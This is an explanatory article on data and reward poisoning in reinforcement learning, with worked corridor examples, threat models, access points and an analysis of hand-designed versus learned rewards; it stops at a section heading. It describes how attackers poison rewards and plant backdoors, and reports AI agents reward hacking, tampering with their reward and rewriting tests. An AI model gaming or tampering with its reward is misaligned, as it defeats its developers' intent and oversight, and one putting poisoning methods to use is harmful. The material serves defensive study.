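# Data poisoning attacks on reward signals in reinforcement learning

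## How rewards guide learning and what it means to poison them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts learns to choose the actions that earn the most reward. Developers use reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, healthcare and recommender systems, and to train language models on human feedback. In reward poisoning, someone other than the agent deliberately alters the rewards, or the data behind them, during training. The rewards are the agent's only information about what its designers want, so rewards that favour the wrong behaviour can teach it that behaviour.

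### A corridor with five squares

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a corridor of five squares. The agent can step left or right. If it steps left from the leftmost square, it hits a wall and stays where it is. Every move reduces the agent's total reward by 0.1, and reaching the goal, the rightmost square, adds 1 and ends the attempt.

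Each square is a *state*, and each kind of step is an *action*. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. The *reward signal* is the sequence of numbers the agent receives, here −0.1 for an ordinary move and 0.9 for the move that reaches the goal. Researchers call the whole set-up, including the probabilities of getting from one state to another, a Markov decision process (MDP).

Most agents value a later reward less than an earlier one. The *discount factor*, γ, sets how much less. In the corridor, γ is 0.9, so a reward loses a tenth of its value with each step of delay. An agent that starts at the leftmost square and walks straight to the goal earns a discounted total of −0.1 − 0.09 − 0.081 + 0.656, or about 0.39.

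That figure is a *Q-value*, the discounted total reward an agent can expect if it takes a given action in a given state and acts as well as possible from then on. The rewards above determine all the Q-values in the corridor.

| Square, from the left | Q-value of stepping right | Q-value of stepping left | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
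| 4 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

The last column is the *action gap*, the difference in long-run value between the best action in a state and an alternative. With more than two actions, the alternative is usually the second-best action. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) defines the term this way. The gap is smallest at the wall because bumping into it wastes only one move. That move lowers the long-run value by 0.1, and delaying everything else by a step lowers it by another 0.04. After a mistake anywhere else, the agent has to walk back.

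A small gap between the values of two actions leaves little room for error in the agent's estimates. Bellemare and colleagues show this with an agent that repeatedly chooses between eating cake and abstaining. Eating cake gives an immediate reward of 1, but half the time it sends the agent to a bad state permanently. They set the numbers so that abstaining is better by an arbitrarily small amount, ε. An estimate that is wrong by ε can lead the agent to eat cake every time, which is the worst policy. With a discount factor of 0.9, that policy loses about 1.8ε, which is more than the gap itself.

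*Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) points out that a learner is more likely to confuse two actions when the gap between their values is small, but the mistake then loses little value. A larger gap makes the mistake more harmful but less likely. This is less reassuring when there is an attacker, because value reflects only what the reward measures, and an attacker may care about something the reward leaves out.

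### One altered reward

An agent does not start out with the table above. In Q-learning, one of the basic algorithms, it keeps a table of estimates and corrects a single entry after each move:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the state, a the action, r the reward and s′ the state the agent lands in. The last term is the best estimate currently in the table for s′. The learning rate α sets how much weight the new experience gets. An attacker who adds δ to the reward changes only r in this formula, and the agent receives only the sum r + δ.

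Suppose the agent has already learned the correct values and steps right from the leftmost square, with a learning rate of 0.5. With the true reward of −0.1, the bracket comes to 0.39 and the estimate stays at 0.39. If an attacker subtracts 0.4 from the reward, the agent receives −0.5, the bracket falls to −0.01, and the new estimate is 0.19. Stepping left now looks better because its estimate is still 0.25. The ranking changed because the attack lowered the estimate for stepping right by α × δ, or 0.2, which is more than the action gap of 0.14.

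The error can spread to other squares. When the agent next steps left from the second square, its update uses the best estimate for the first square, which is now 0.25 instead of 0.39. The error can also fade, since one unpoisoned reward for stepping right from the wall raises the estimate for that step to 0.29, again higher than the estimate for stepping left.

Stepping right would remain the better action even if the attacker subtracted 0.4 from the reward for every step right out of that square. Its true long-run value under the altered rewards would be −0.01, against −0.11 for stepping left first, because bumping into the wall only delays the same penalty and adds a move. Flipping the agent's estimates therefore does not necessarily change the policy it ends up learning, even with a change as large as 0.4, which is 40% of the range of the honest rewards (−0.1 to 0.9). Zhang and colleagues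 prove that a Q-learning agent ends up with the correct policy whatever the attacker does, provided each change stays below a limit that grows with the smallest action gap.

### Three kinds of reward

The corridor has a *hand-designed* reward, meaning that people wrote the rule or program that computes it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives another example, a small grid world where an agent pushes objects around. The agent's reward is the number of diamonds minus the number of rocks in a goal area.

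Many goals are hard to write down that way. A *learned* reward comes from a model that developers fit to data, usually people's judgements of which behaviour is better. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) lists Atari games among the tasks agents have mastered with learned rewards.

A *shaped* reward has extra terms that guide or speed up learning. In the corridor, a designer might add 0.05 for every step towards the goal and subtract 0.05 for every step away, so that the agent gets useful feedback before it first reaches the goal. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes how, for language models, the extra terms can reward progress on intermediate steps when the basic reward covers only the final outcome.

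Designers can combine these kinds of reward, for example by adding hand-written terms to a learned one. To corrupt a hand-written reward, an attacker has to alter its code, its inputs or its output. An attacker can also corrupt a learned reward by altering the data that developers used to fit the model.

### What an attacker can do, know and want

Security researchers describe an attack by its *threat model*, which sets out what the attacker can change, how much they can change, what they know and what their goal is. Published work on reward poisoning varies on all four, so results mean little without the threat model.

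Zhang and colleagues place the attacker between the environment and the agent, where they can change each reward before the agent receives it. In other work, the attacker edits the rewards in a stored dataset before training begins, which is easier because all the data are available at once. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that trains on an untrusted simulator. They treat attacks on the agent's observations or actions as separate problems.

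Attackers differ in how much they know. A *white-box* attacker knows the environment and the learning algorithm. The attacker in the corridor example can also read the agent's table of estimates at every step, and lacks only advance knowledge of random events. Few real attackers would know this much, but the assumption is useful for proving what no attacker could do. A *black-box* attacker lacks this knowledge. In the version studied by Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, the attacker first estimates a model of the environment and then plans as though the estimate were correct. They prove their results for the white-box case and support the black-box case with experiments.

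In an *adaptive* attack, the attacker chooses changes to the rewards based on what the agent has learned so far, while in a non-adaptive attack, the attacker makes the same change whenever the same move comes up.

Papers limit how much an attacker can change rewards in several ways, and their terms are inconsistent. *Perturbation size* is the largest change to any single reward, which Zhang and colleagues cap at a fixed number Δ. *Attack cost* is a total over the whole of training. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues define it as the sum of all the changes, ignoring sign, and count a target as attackable only if this sum grows more slowly than the number of training episodes. Zhang and colleagues define it as the number of steps on which the agent's estimates do not yet produce the behaviour the attacker wants, so an attack with very large changes can still have a low cost. *Robust In-Context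 Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) sets a budget and also restricts the attacker to a fraction of the time steps.

The same attacks can rank differently under these limits. Changing ten rewards by 1 each adds up to the same total as changing a thousand rewards by 0.01 each, but each change is a hundred times larger in the first case. A claim that "small" changes suffice is therefore incomplete without the measure used.

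An attacker's least specific aim is to make the agent perform badly. The attacker in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* wants only to lower the agent's return. Other attackers want the agent to learn particular behaviour, called a *target policy*. This policy need not cover every state. In the corridor example, the attacker wants the agent to keep walking into the wall whenever it stands at the leftmost square, and has no preference elsewhere. A *backdoor* is narrower still, because the agent behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears. Ordinary testing can therefore miss the planted behaviour.

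### What reward poisoning is not

Much of the earlier work on attacking reinforcement learning concerned agents that had finished training. In these *test-time* attacks, the attacker distorts what the agent perceives, for instance by changing a few pixels in a video game frame, so that the agent picks the wrong action. The policy doesn't change, so the agent acts normally again once the distortion stops. Poisoning changes the policy itself, and the change can persist after the attacker loses access.

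The distinction between training and deployment is less clear for in-context reinforcement learning, where a model with fixed weights adapts to a new task from the rewards in its recent history. False rewards can therefore mislead the model after deployment, because it is still learning in this sense.

*Reward hacking*, which needs no attacker, occurs when an agent finds behaviour that scores well under the reward as written but fails to do what the designers intended. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) cites a boat-racing agent that circled in a small lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets, and lost every race. Reward shaping can make the problem worse, since each added term gives the agent something else to exploit.

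Language models also hack their rewards. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared closely related models on the same tool-use tasks and found substantially more exploitation after reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports rates for one such pair from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, the version trained with reinforcement learning. It calls the evidence suggestive because it comes from a single model family. These figures give anyone investigating a misbehaving agent a reason to rule out an ordinary flaw in the reward before suspecting sabotage. The remedies also differ, since a better reward function can cure hacking but can't stop an outsider from rewriting the reward afterwards.

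In *reward tampering*, the agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. Everitt and colleagues (2019) distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its input. One of their examples involves a real bug in some versions of a Super Mario game that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could in principle use this bug to set its own score.

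The 2019 paper distinguishes tampering from the "gaming" of a flawed reward, while *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) counts tampering as one form of reward hacking, alongside rewriting software tests. Under both definitions, the agent is responsible for tampering, whereas in poisoning it is the victim.

The 2017 paper by Everitt and colleagues gives a framework for several of these cases. It distinguishes the true reward, which reflects what the designers want, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. A corruption function, which can differ from state to state, turns the true reward into the observed one. In the lagoon, it turns a true reward of zero into a high score. In another of the paper's examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The corruption in these examples is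 part of the environment and the agent happens upon it, whereas a poisoner chooses δ and can change it as the agent learns.

They also prove that if an agent has no information about the corruption, its worst-case shortfall in true reward is at least half that of the worst possible policy, whatever policy it follows. This is because every possible world has a counterpart in which the true rewards are reversed and the corruption offsets the reversal, so the agent observes the same rewards in both. The proof does not depend on where the corruption comes from, so it also applies to poisoning. Defences therefore have to assume something about which rewards are uncorrupted, or about how far the false ones can differ from the true ones.

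The cap on perturbation size in the corridor assumes that the observed reward never differs from the true one by more than a small amount. Everitt and colleagues considered an assumption of this type and rejected it because all of their examples violate it. The robot in the shower, for instance, observes the maximum reward when the true reward may be zero. The cap suits an attacker who has reason to keep each change small, but it would not cover a broken sensor.

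## Why attackers would target the reward, and who can reach it

*Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ilahi, Usama and colleagues, 2020) lists four possible targets for an attacker who wants an agent to misbehave: the state the agent observes, its actions, its model and its reward. The main argument for choosing the reward is that it determines which action counts as best. Lei, Ye and colleagues (2023) give the example of an autonomous car whose reward for an action is changed from +1 to −1. An attacker who distorts the car's camera image has to find a distortion that produces the wrong turn, while one who controls the reward only has to give the right action a low reward, and the learning algorithm then trains the car to avoid it.

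Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, go further and warn that even small disturbances to the reward can lead an agent to a policy far from the intended one, though this can't be true of every task. In the corridor, subtracting 40% of the reward range from one move left the best policy unchanged. The example from Lei and colleagues reverses the sign of the reward, which is not a small disturbance.

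Poisoning rewards also appeals to attackers because the damage can last, and it spreads if developers copy the poisoned policy into every car or robot they ship. Further training on honest rewards can sometimes repair the policy, just as one honest reward restored the correct ranking in the corridor, but it can also make the damage worse. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, used poisoned training examples to teach two language models to consult an outside tool that the attacker controlled. The attack succeeded in at most 0.2% of cases before reinforcement learning, and afterwards in 40–98% of cases on inputs like those used in training and 13–30% on new ones. The rewards were honest throughout, but the tool gave correct answers, so the models earned more reward by consulting it than by relying on their own attempts. Although Zhang poisoned training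 examples rather than rewards, the result means developers can't rely on later training to remove planted behaviour.

In *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022), Demontis, Gupta and colleagues distinguish attackers who want a particular wrong action, such as steering the wrong way in a turn, from those who want to stop the agent from learning its task. A seller might want a system to recommend its products, and a political group might want a chatbot to favour its views. In *Insider Training*, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues consider employees and misaligned AI models the most capable attackers because they have direct access to datasets and reward mechanisms.

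Even so, Wu and colleagues find that most published attacks tamper with the agent's observations, and relatively few with rewards or actions. They trace the observation attacks to earlier work on fooling image classifiers. The focus on observations therefore partly reflects where the research began, and is a poor guide to what a real attacker would choose.

### Points of access

Recommender systems often take their rewards from their users' behavior. A 2020 paper by Zhang, Ma and colleagues lists clicks, purchases and time spent on a page as typical rewards, and Google researchers described a YouTube recommender of this kind in 2019. Anyone with an account can click, so an attacker with many fake accounts can supply false rewards without breaking into the system.

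These attackers have little control over each reward, because they can influence only the rewards for items the system shows them and cannot make a fake click count more than a real one. But if a click counts as 1 and no click as 0, every false click changes a reward by its entire range. The number of false clicks is therefore a more useful measure of such an attack than a cap on perturbation size.

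Chatbot users can also supply rewards. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes attackers who repeatedly draw biased answers out of a chatbot and give them a "thumbs up", gradually shifting the model without access to the company's internal systems. This works only if the developer trains on the ratings, as OpenAI has done. In May 2025 it said that an update to GPT-4o had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably helped make the model excessively flattering. Nobody had attacked the system, but this suggests that user ratings can affect the behaviour of a widely used model. A small group of attackers would have much less influence than the whole user base.

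Paid annotators are few, so each one has more influence on the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a *reward model*, which developers train on pairs of outputs labelled with the one a person prefers (*preference data*). For InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and compare answers. A dishonest contractor in a group that size could supply a noticeable share of the labels. Deliberate mislabelling would also be hard to recognise, because the contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons.

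Annotators affect rewards indirectly, though. A false label changes the agent's rewards only if the reward model learns from it, but the model may then repeat the mistake on outputs that no annotator has seen.

Developers can also download preference data that others collected. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) warns that an attacker who controls a site hosting part of a large dataset can change the content at any time, even after others have inspected it. The warning is about text and images gathered from the web, which usually contain no rewards, but it also applies to files of preference labels or of recorded rewards for an agent that learns from a fixed log.

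Robots and autonomous cars do much of their training in simulators, and the simulator often computes the reward. Its supplier could therefore change the reward directly, which is the situation Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues consider. Lei and colleagues identify network links and cloud services as weak points in training platforms, but they are discussing attackers who want to read private data, and changing a reward also requires write access. Demontis and colleagues include attackers who can alter the learning algorithm's code, though someone with that much access has little need to poison rewards.

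### Did Tay learn from rewards?

Papers on reward poisoning have few real incidents to cite. One they cite is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Users quickly got it to post racist and misogynistic messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Zhang, Ma and colleagues present Tay as an example of people corrupting an agent through user feedback, and mention it alongside chatbots that are rewarded for long conversations or for pleasing the user.

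The public record doesn't show that Tay learned from rewards. Microsoft's Peter Lee blamed Tay's offensive posts on a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, but the company never published a technical account of how Tay learned. Many of the posts came from a feature that repeated whatever users told Tay to repeat, which requires no learning. Others may have reflected what Tay picked up from conversations, but a program can learn to imitate text without receiving a reward.

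Tay is good evidence that strangers will organise to corrupt a public chatbot with no obvious financial motive, and that they can do it within hours, but it is weak evidence about reward poisoning.

### Altering observations or actions instead

A trained agent's observations are often the easiest target to reach. For example, anyone can put a misleading sign beside a road. Wu and colleagues describe an attack that manipulated simulated robots and cars through their observations, without any access to the victim's policy. As with any test-time attack, the effect lasts only while the observations are being distorted.

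Altering observations during training can have a lasting effect. *Execute Order 66* (Foley, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) altered what agents saw while learning to play Atari games, but left their rewards unchanged. The attackers wanted each agent to play normally until it reached a chosen moment in the game, and then make a chosen wrong move. In the submarine game Seaquest, unpoisoned agents responded 72% of the time to the chosen moment by moving up and right while firing. The attackers altered a quarter of the training images, changing each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is very hard to see. The poisoned agents made the attackers' chosen move 66–93% of the time, depending on the move.

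The attack cut the agents' average score by roughly half for three of the four chosen moves, a drop that a developer would probably notice. The exception was a move that closely resembled the normal one. A second version, which used a watermark as the trigger, did less damage in the simpler game Breakout. The attackers altered 5% of the images in that game, and the agents made the chosen move at least 97% of the time when the watermark appeared.

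Foley and colleagues describe their set-up as more realistic than earlier targeted attacks, which assumed control over the agent's policy and rewards. Their attacker changes very little but needs to know a lot about the agent. The agents discarded old experience as they learned, so the attacker had to read the agent's current parameters and prepare new image alterations to match. When the team prepared the images using a different agent, the attack failed in every case, even when they altered all the training images. A non-adaptive reward attacker doesn't need to read the agent's parameters but must be able to change rewards, and neither kind of access is clearly easier to get.

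To alter actions during training, an attacker has to intercept the agent's commands before they reach the environment, which requires much the same position as changing rewards in transit. Suppose the agent chooses to drive straight and the attacker makes the car turn right. The agent then attributes the result of the turn to driving straight. But the car does turn, so anyone who compares the agent's commands with the car's movements can spot the interference.

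### Stealth and the need for deep access

Wu and colleagues argue that poisoned rewards and poisoned observations are both hard to trace because neural networks are opaque. One reason to think poisoned rewards are harder to detect is that the images and actions in the training data remain genuine, but Foley and colleagues' results weaken that argument because their altered images also looked normal.

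A false reward can be easy to detect if the reward is hand-designed. In the corridor, a developer with a clean copy of the rule can recompute the reward for every recorded move and look for differences. This check fails if the attacker has changed the rule and the developer has no clean copy. Human feedback is harder to check because no rule gives the correct rating for a joke or a piece of advice. Reward poisoning is therefore likely to be hardest to detect when the rewards come from people.

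For an insider with broad permissions, poisoning the reward looks like a roundabout method, because someone who can rewrite rewards inside a company's training system may also be able to change the code or replace the finished model. *AI Integrity* raises the possibility that an attacker could train a poisoned model elsewhere and substitute its weights for the real ones.

This objection is persuasive for a hand-designed reward that a company computes on its own machines. It is weaker when access is divided, for instance when a contractor maintains the program that grades a model's answers but can't access the model itself. Draganov and colleagues study a related case, in which a grader gives poisoned rewards to the model it is grading. The objection largely fails for ratings and preference labels, because developers invite outsiders to supply them. Fewer people can reach a hand-designed reward,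 which is an advantage however sensitive the reward is to small changes. That advantage disappears if the reward counts clicks or if the developer runs it in someone else's simulator.

### Exposure today

Microsoft's security researchers treat the supply chain for training data and models as a current risk. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) describes how attackers can hijack coding agents through poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights. The consequences include remote code execution, where an attacker runs programs on someone else's computer. The attacker doesn't need to break into the developer's systems, because the developer downloads the poisoned file.

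Much of this risk does not involve reward poisoning. A poisoned checkpoint contains behaviour the model has already learned, and a poisoned dataset affects rewards only if it contains rewards or the data used to compute them. The report is better evidence that attackers could reach preference data than that they have.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of reward poisoning outside research. The closest candidates are fake clicks and reviews, which are common and have probably reached some systems that learn from engagement. To prove that they poisoned an agent, an investigator would need evidence that the false rewards entered its training and changed what it learned. Outsiders can rarely get this evidence because companies seldom publish their training data. The lack of documented cases is therefore only weak evidence that none have occurred.

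## The case that hand-designed rewards resist small perturbations

A hand-designed reward is usually harder for outsiders to reach than a learned one. It may also be less sensitive to small changes. The main reason to think so comes from research on *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered slightly, often invisibly, to make a neural network give the wrong output.

### Adversarial examples against trained agents

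In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked agents already trained to play four Atari games. Each agent's policy was a neural network that read the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, as 28,224 numbers between 0 and 1. Changing each number by at most 0.001 often cut the agent's score by half or more. The smallest step between two shades in an ordinary digital image is about four times as large, so the altered frames look identical to the originals when saved in the usual format. Another version changed a few pixels by a lot. In Pong, it drew a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed.

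All three learning algorithms in the study produced vulnerable policies. The attack still worked, though less well, when the attackers couldn't see the agent's network and had to prepare the changes on a network they had trained themselves. *RoAd-RL* (2026) credits the team with the first systematic demonstration of this weakness, and nobody has removed it since. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) still describes such agents as vulnerable, and *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) cites evidence that even agents trained to resist these attacks remain susceptible to some of them. The problem also extends to physical robots. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) lowered robots' success rates by adding a patch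 to their camera images.

These attacks alter the inputs to a trained policy, not the rewards. They matter here because a learned reward is often a neural network too, and it may take the same images as input.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) gives a simple account of why tiny changes can have large effects. Suppose a function multiplies each of its *n* inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have an average size of *m*, and an attacker shifts every input by ε in whichever direction raises the output, the output rises by ε × *m* × *n*. With ε at 0.001 and *m* at 0.1, the output rises by about 2.8 for a function of 28,224 inputs, but by only 0.0002 for a function of two.

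Having many inputs makes a function vulnerable only if its weights don't shrink enough as inputs are added. A function that averages the brightness of 28,224 pixels gives each one a weight of 1/28,224, so the same attack moves it by only 0.001. In trained networks, the weights apparently don't shrink enough. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, prepared the same images at several resolutions and found that adversarial examples became easier to construct as the resolution rose, across a range of network designs. They leave open whether the cause lies in the geometry of high-dimensional data or in the networks themselves.

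### The argument

Nobody appears to have published the full argument for hand-designed rewards in control tasks, but several works contain parts of it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warns that sophisticated rewards may depend on neural networks, which are vulnerable to adversarial examples, and that a learned reward with many inputs may take absurdly high values in some direction. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, rates training on a learned reward as high risk because the training pushes the agent to find the reward model's mistakes. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calls rule-based rewards "resistant to manipulation or exploitation", but it is discussing mathematics and coding problems for a language model.

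Reconstructed in its strongest form, the argument begins with adversarial examples, which work against functions that combine thousands of inputs using weights no person chose. A hand-written reward for a control task usually depends on a few variables, such as the positions of a robot's gripper and its target, so an attacker has few small changes to add up. The designer chose every coefficient, and anyone with the code can inspect it and work out the reward for any input. False labels can't corrupt the reward because it wasn't fitted to data.

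*CriticHack* (2026) gives some support to the claim that hand-designed rewards resist small perturbations. It trained the same robot policy to open a drawer, using different rewards. With Robometer, a learned model that scores the robot's performance visually, the robot succeeded more often but also failed more often by going for the wrong object. The simulator's programmed reward raised success at least as much without changing the rate of wrong-object failures. That rate differed by 9.2 percentage points between the two rewards. A second learned reward model also increased wrong-object failures.

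The robot found the flaw in the learned reward through ordinary training, so this experiment shows reward hacking rather than an attack. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) cites reward hacking as its reason for avoiding neural reward models on reasoning tasks. The comparison also favours the programmed reward for a reason that has little to do with hand design. The programmed reward used the simulator's exact record of which drawer was open, whereas the learned models had to infer this from images.

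An agent or attacker may also be unable to exploit some weaknesses in a learned reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* points out that an agent can't feed arbitrary images to the model that scores it. It has to create a situation in its environment that produces a misleading image. An outsider who can edit the images directly doesn't have this difficulty.

### Three meanings of "sensitive"

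The argument conflates three properties that need separate definitions. In the first, R(x) is the reward for x, the list of numbers that the reward function takes as input.

*Input sensitivity* is how much the reward changes when those numbers change slightly:

input sensitivity at x = the largest |R(x′) − R(x)|, over every x′ in which no number differs from x by more than ε

*Data sensitivity* applies to a reward that developers fitted to a dataset D:

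data sensitivity = the largest |R_D′(x) − R_D(x)|, over every input x and every dataset D′ that differs from D in at most k examples

*Policy sensitivity* is how much the agent's behaviour changes when the reward values change slightly. If π_R is the policy the agent learns from reward R, then:

policy sensitivity = the largest difference between π_R′ and π_R, over every R′ that stays within ε of R for every state and action

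The difference between two policies could mean the share of states in which they choose different actions, or the true reward that the agent loses by following the second policy instead of the first. These measures can give different results, as the example below shows.

Input sensitivity matters if an attacker can tamper with what the reward function reads, data sensitivity matters if an attacker can alter the examples it is based on, and policy sensitivity matters if an attacker can change the reward after the function computes it.

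*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses policy sensitivity in two steps. First, if no reward changes by more than ε, no optimal Q-value changes by more than ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, because a change of ε at every time step adds up to at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ). Optimal Q-values therefore respond smoothly to changes in the reward. With γ at 0.9, for example, the limit is 10ε.

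The smoothness ends at the second step, where the agent picks the action with the highest Q-value. If two actions are tied, the slightest change can decide between them. Xu is mainly interested in language models, but the mathematics applies to Markov decision processes in general, whether a person or a neural network produced the reward.

### A reward for reaching a goal

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, studied a small grid in which an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal square and 0 otherwise. A hand-written rule computes this reward by checking whether the agent now covers a square where the goal was visible a moment earlier. The team also trained a neural network to predict the reward from 11 × 11 greyscale images, using examples in which the goal was in either the top left or bottom right corner.

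On scenes like those in its training data, the network closely matched the rule, but it had instead learned to give a reward of about 1 when no goal was visible and about 0 when one was. This worked because the agent hides the goal by standing on it. When the team removed the goal from the scene, the network's output was close to 1, although the agent had not reached a goal. When they added a second goal, the output was close to 0 even though the agent had just reached the first. With many goals in the scene, the output was negative.

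The hand-written rule gets all of these scenes right. If it reads the positions of the agent and the goal from the program, slight changes in the brightness of the image can't affect it. The rule is also much easier to check because it fits in a sentence. To find out what the network was computing, the team had to map which pixels influenced its output and then build test scenes by hand. Those scenes show how badly a learned reward can go wrong when its input changes in a way a person would find trivial, but they don't measure sensitivity to small perturbations, because they differed from the training scenes by whole objects.

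A hand-written reward has no dataset to alter, so its sensitivity to data is zero by definition. In practice, designers often adjust its coefficients after watching trial runs. An attacker could fake those runs, but would have to mislead the person who decides on each adjustment.

So the argument succeeds for input sensitivity and data sensitivity, but not for policy sensitivity. Suppose an attacker intercepts the reward r after the rule has computed it and adds δ, so the agent receives r + δ. If a neural network produces the same rewards as the rule, agents trained on either face the same Q-values and action gaps, and an attacker who changes those rewards can mislead both agents equally easily. The rule's clarity and small number of inputs don't help, because the attacker changes only its output.

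Majadas, García and Fernández (2021), in *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards*, tested agents in a grid world where only the goal gives a reward, about as simple as a hand-designed reward can be. Carefully chosen changes to the rewards still misled the agents. Policies were more robust when agents explored less, so a policy's sensitivity to corrupted rewards depends partly on how the agent learns, which the reward's designer may not control.

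Simple goal rewards can even make ties more common. In an open grid, an agent that has to travel five squares right and five squares up can start with either move and arrive just as soon. An arbitrarily small bonus for one of them determines which it chooses. This reward is extremely sensitive if we measure policy difference by how often the agent's action changes across states, since it can change in many of them, but not sensitive at all if we measure the true reward lost. The appropriate measure depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who only wants the agent to fail gains nothing from the change, but someone who wants a delivery robot to pass a particular shop might. Where one action is clearly better than the others, the attacker needs a larger change, and its size depends on the action gap.

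High input sensitivity doesn't imply high policy sensitivity either. When Michaud and colleagues placed goals in both corners of the grid, their faulty network gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 for everything else. Reaching a goal was still the best option, and agents trained on the network did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true reward. In the Atari game Seaquest, a reward network had learned to rely on the score display. Its output became noisy when the display was removed, yet an agent trained on it without the display performed somewhat comparably. Michaud and colleagues attribute this partly to luck. If the grid had contained an object that made all the goals disappear, the network would have rewarded the agent for going to that object instead.

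### Thresholds, sensors and learned perception

Some hand-written rewards, particularly in robotics, are highly sensitive to their inputs. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) gives the full reward for a robot that learns to pick up an object. One term is the negative distance between the gripper and the object. If the measured position of either is off by a centimetre, this term is off by at most a centimetre.

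The success term is less resistant to small perturbations. It adds a fixed bonus if the robot has a firm grip on something and its gripper is more than 7 cm above the base. With a firm grip, the robot gets no bonus at 6.9 cm and the whole bonus at 7.1 cm. Close to the threshold, the input sensitivity is therefore the full size of the bonus, however small ε is. Further away it is zero, so a small measurement error matters only for attempts that end near 7 cm.

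This reward also shows the benefit of readable code. A reader can see from the formula that the success term doesn't check which object the robot is holding, so picking up the wrong one would earn the same bonus. *CriticHack* needed repeated training runs to establish a similar weakness in its learned rewards.

A correct rule can also receive false readings, as with the robot in the shower described by Everitt and colleagues. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and closes its eyes. These rewards aren't strictly sensitive to small changes in their inputs, because the readings change a great deal, but the physical cause can be as minor as a piece of tape over a lens. Having few inputs is a disadvantage here because the rule has no other readings that might contradict the false one.

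The most serious exception arises when the reward's variables come from sensors. In a simulator, the reward code can read exact positions from memory. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that a real-world robot has to work out its reward from its own sensors, and that some designers build whole computer vision systems to do this. The robot that learned to pick things up found its target by combining pixels of a certain colour with data from a depth camera. Its distance term uses only a few coordinates, but those coordinates depend on thousands of pixels, and another object of the same colour could shift them a long way.

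If the vision system is a neural network f and the hand-written rule is R, the reward for an image x is R(f(x)). Small changes to the image can cause large changes in f(x), which can in turn change the reward. If R gives a bonus at a threshold, even a slight error in f(x) may trigger the whole bonus. The reward also depends on the examples used to train f, which someone could poison.

Vision errors can disrupt training even without an attacker. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) trained a robot arm to reach a target using an all-or-nothing reward based on camera images. Many of the negative rewards were wrong, and without correction the training eventually diverged. After the researchers filtered and rebalanced the rewards, the arm got about as close to the target as one trained with exact information, so such errors can be manageable when no attacker chooses them.

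More capable vision models still make basic mistakes. *RoboReward* (2026) used Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics, to score real robot runs out of 5. The model gave a 2 to a robot that had pulled a drawer open, and a 5 to one that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it in the air above. The model was acting as a learned reward, but a hand-written rule that rewarded the robot whenever the same model reported success would repeat its errors.

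Designers can avoid the problem by adding sensors to the environment, such as a switch that closes when the drawer opens. The reward then depends on a single input that is hard to misread. But someone has to install the switch, and *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* describes many such solutions as manual and tedious.

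## How large a reward change must be to alter the learned behaviour

For simple agents, Zhang and colleagues derive a reward-change threshold below which every attack on the learned policy eventually fails, and a higher threshold above which some attack succeeds.

### How far the estimates can move

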